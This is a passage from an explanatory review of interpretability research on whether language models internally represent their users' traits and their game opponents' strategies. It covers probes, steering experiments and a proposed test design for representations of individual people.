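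Even a perfect score on these probes wouldn't show that the model had adapted to a particular person. Dividing people at the median creates two types, and the probe only has to identify which type a participant belongs to.

### Estimates of a user's age and other traits

Most probes that look for a chatbot's representation of its user also look for types of people. In 2025, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* tested whether Llama-3.2-3B keeps track of a user's age group, using 600 artificial conversations with children, adolescents, adults and older adults. Some of the probes were 95% accurate.

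The project then switched users partway through a conversation. In one example, a child asks about dinosaurs, then says that he has to go to bed and his mother is taking over. After an announcement like this, the probe identified the new age group almost immediately. Without one, it took between zero and two turns on average, depending on the new user's age group.

Such a short lag is hard to interpret, as it was in the games where an opponent changed habits. The model may have revised its estimate of who was typing, or the probe may have responded to the latest message, whose topic had changed from teddy bears to a memo about project deadlines. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by having the same adult ask about dinosaurs on her child's behalf and checking whether the probe's output changes.

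In 2024, Chen and colleagues published probes that predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a model's internal activations, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg later found that the wording of the conversations alone predicted these traits with accuracies of 0.91 to 0.98. This makes it more plausible that the probes detect wording rather than an estimate of the user. The probe scores therefore can't establish that the model forms such an estimate, though they don't rule it out.

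Llama also did poorly when asked directly for the user's age group, answering "child" for most users whatever their actual group. Steering its internal states towards the correct group improved its answers, and the project concludes that steering can unlock knowledge the model already has. A simpler explanation is that steering towards a group, such as "older adult", supplies the answer, which could happen even if the model had no estimate of the user.

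*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of these problems by using real conversations and looking for what the model would answer about its user, whether or not the answer was true. It also showed that probes can transfer poorly from artificial prompts to natural conversations. Probes trained on prompts that openly stated a user's traits scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, compared with about 0.7 for probes trained on natural conversations.

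The method uses two copies of one language model, both with fixed weights. The first copy processes a conversation, and a small trained component compresses its internal state into 128 numbers. The second copy receives only a question about the user, not the conversation, while another trained component adds the 128 numbers to its internal state. Training adjusts the two components until the second copy answers as the model would after processing the conversation. The second copy therefore gets all its information about the user from those 128 numbers.

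Holmov and colleagues then changed the numbers, for example from the average for users the model classified as men to the average for those it classified as women. In Llama-3.1-8B, this flipped 78% of the model's answers about the targeted trait, compared with 21% for ordinary steering of the same strength and 13% for a random change. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses these numbers than a probe score is. However, the edit also changed 37% of the answers about the user's other traits.

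The 78% also comes from testing on the same sort of question that the method used in training. For other behaviour, the evidence is mainly examples, such as a different film recommendation or a new main character in a story. The method covers 13 traits, including gender, education and continent. Two users with the same values for all 13 could have very different habits, but the 128 numbers were not trained to distinguish them.

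### Estimates of an opponent

Games allow a better test of whether a model uses its estimate, because researchers can calculate which move is best given that estimate. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, from May 2026, ran this kind of test on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In one set of games, the model and its opponent each chose between actions A and B for up to 30 rounds. The opponent chose A with a fixed probability that the model didn't know.

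Probes of the models' internal states estimated this probability more accurately than the models' own answers did. But the researchers also fitted the same kind of simple predictor directly to the information in the prompt, and it was nearly as accurate as the probe. The best estimate of how often an opponent plays A is close to how often she has played it so far, so the probe may again have recovered only her past moves.

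The result was different when the model had to decide which of two types an opponent belonged to. A predictor fitted directly to the prompt performed near chance, while probes of the two larger models were right more than 75% of the time in the simplest version. The models had therefore partly combined the record with the descriptions of the types. The probes' accuracy dropped below 65% when each type had one strategy for "blue" rounds and another for "red" ones.

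The researchers also checked whether these estimates changed as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose one type plays A 70% of the time and the other 40%. Each time the opponent plays A, the log-odds in favour of the first type should rise by

ln(0.7/0.4) = 0.56

and the rise should be the same in round 20 as in round two. Early in the games, the estimates did change by about the right amount. Later they changed too little, and by round 10 the correlation between the actual and correct changes had fallen to less than half its initial value. In Llama, the opponent's first and most recent actions were also the easiest to read from the internal states, and those in the middle were the hardest. A model like this could miss a change of habit in the middle of a long game even though the whole record is in its prompt.

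To test whether the estimates affected play, the researchers steered the models towards a different opponent strategy. In about 70% of trials, this moved the model's choices closer to how it plays against an opponent who actually uses that strategy, compared with 50% expected by chance. In a version of poker, steering gpt-oss towards the belief that its opponent held a better card worked only about half the time. The probe's direction therefore has only a little influence on play.

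The models would have earned more points by relying more on the strategy read by the probe. The best reply to that strategy would have outscored the model's own play in about 95% of the games with actions A and B. One reason the models fell short was a bias towards the letter A. When A was the best reply, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9, but they were much less consistent in choosing B when B was best.

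The lost points show that the models failed to use readily available information. They don't prove that the models had a separate internal estimate and ignored it, because simple counting predicts these opponents about as well as the probe does. The researchers add that the probe may capture only one part of a richer representation that guides play, which would also explain why steering had a weak effect. The opponents in these games followed fixed probabilities, so the study doesn't show how the models represent real people.

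### From one individual to another

The interventions so far change a skill level, an age group or an opponent's strategy. To get evidence that a model represents an individual, researchers would have to alter its representation of one person and see its behaviour shift towards that of another particular person.

Swapping the player vectors in Hanna's chess models comes close to finding a representation of the person, but Hanna put those vectors into the models and so knew where they were. It is harder to tell whether a language model forms something similar on its own when it reads a person's record.

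Suppose Ana and Ben are rock-paper-scissors players of the same type, and neither appears in the model's training data. Both repeat 70% of their winning moves, but after a tie Ana plays scissors 80% of the time and Ben plays paper 80% of the time, with their remaining moves split evenly. Researchers could run the model on many separate stretches of each player's record and average its internal states for each player, since a single state would also reflect the last few moves. They would then subtract Ana's average from Ben's, add the difference to the model's internal states as it processes Ana's record, and collect its forecasts. They would add only the difference because copying the entire state from Ben's record would repeat the history swap in another form.

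The test also needs a third player of the same type, Cara, who plays rock after 80% of ties. The table shows forecasts for the move after a tie and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) each would score on Ben's and Cara's actual moves.

| Forecast after a tie | Scissors | Paper | Rock | NLL on Ben's moves | NLL on Cara's moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.09 | 2.09 |
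| After a shift to Ben's habit | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 2.09 |
| After damage that leaves the model guessing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Damage alone nearly halves the NLL on Ben's moves, because spreading the probability evenly fits him better than Ana's habit does. Without Cara for comparison, researchers could mistake this improvement for a shift towards Ben. A real shift should improve the forecasts for Ben but not for Cara, and adding the difference between Cara and Ana should improve them for Cara but not for Ben. Forecasts after a win should stay at about 0.70 throughout, since all three players have the same habit after winning.

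The same design could work for writing. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) applies steering to personalised text. Researchers could use steering to shift a model from one writer towards another of the same age, profession and subject. People who know the work of both writers, and of a similar third writer, could then judge which of the three the new text most resembles in style.
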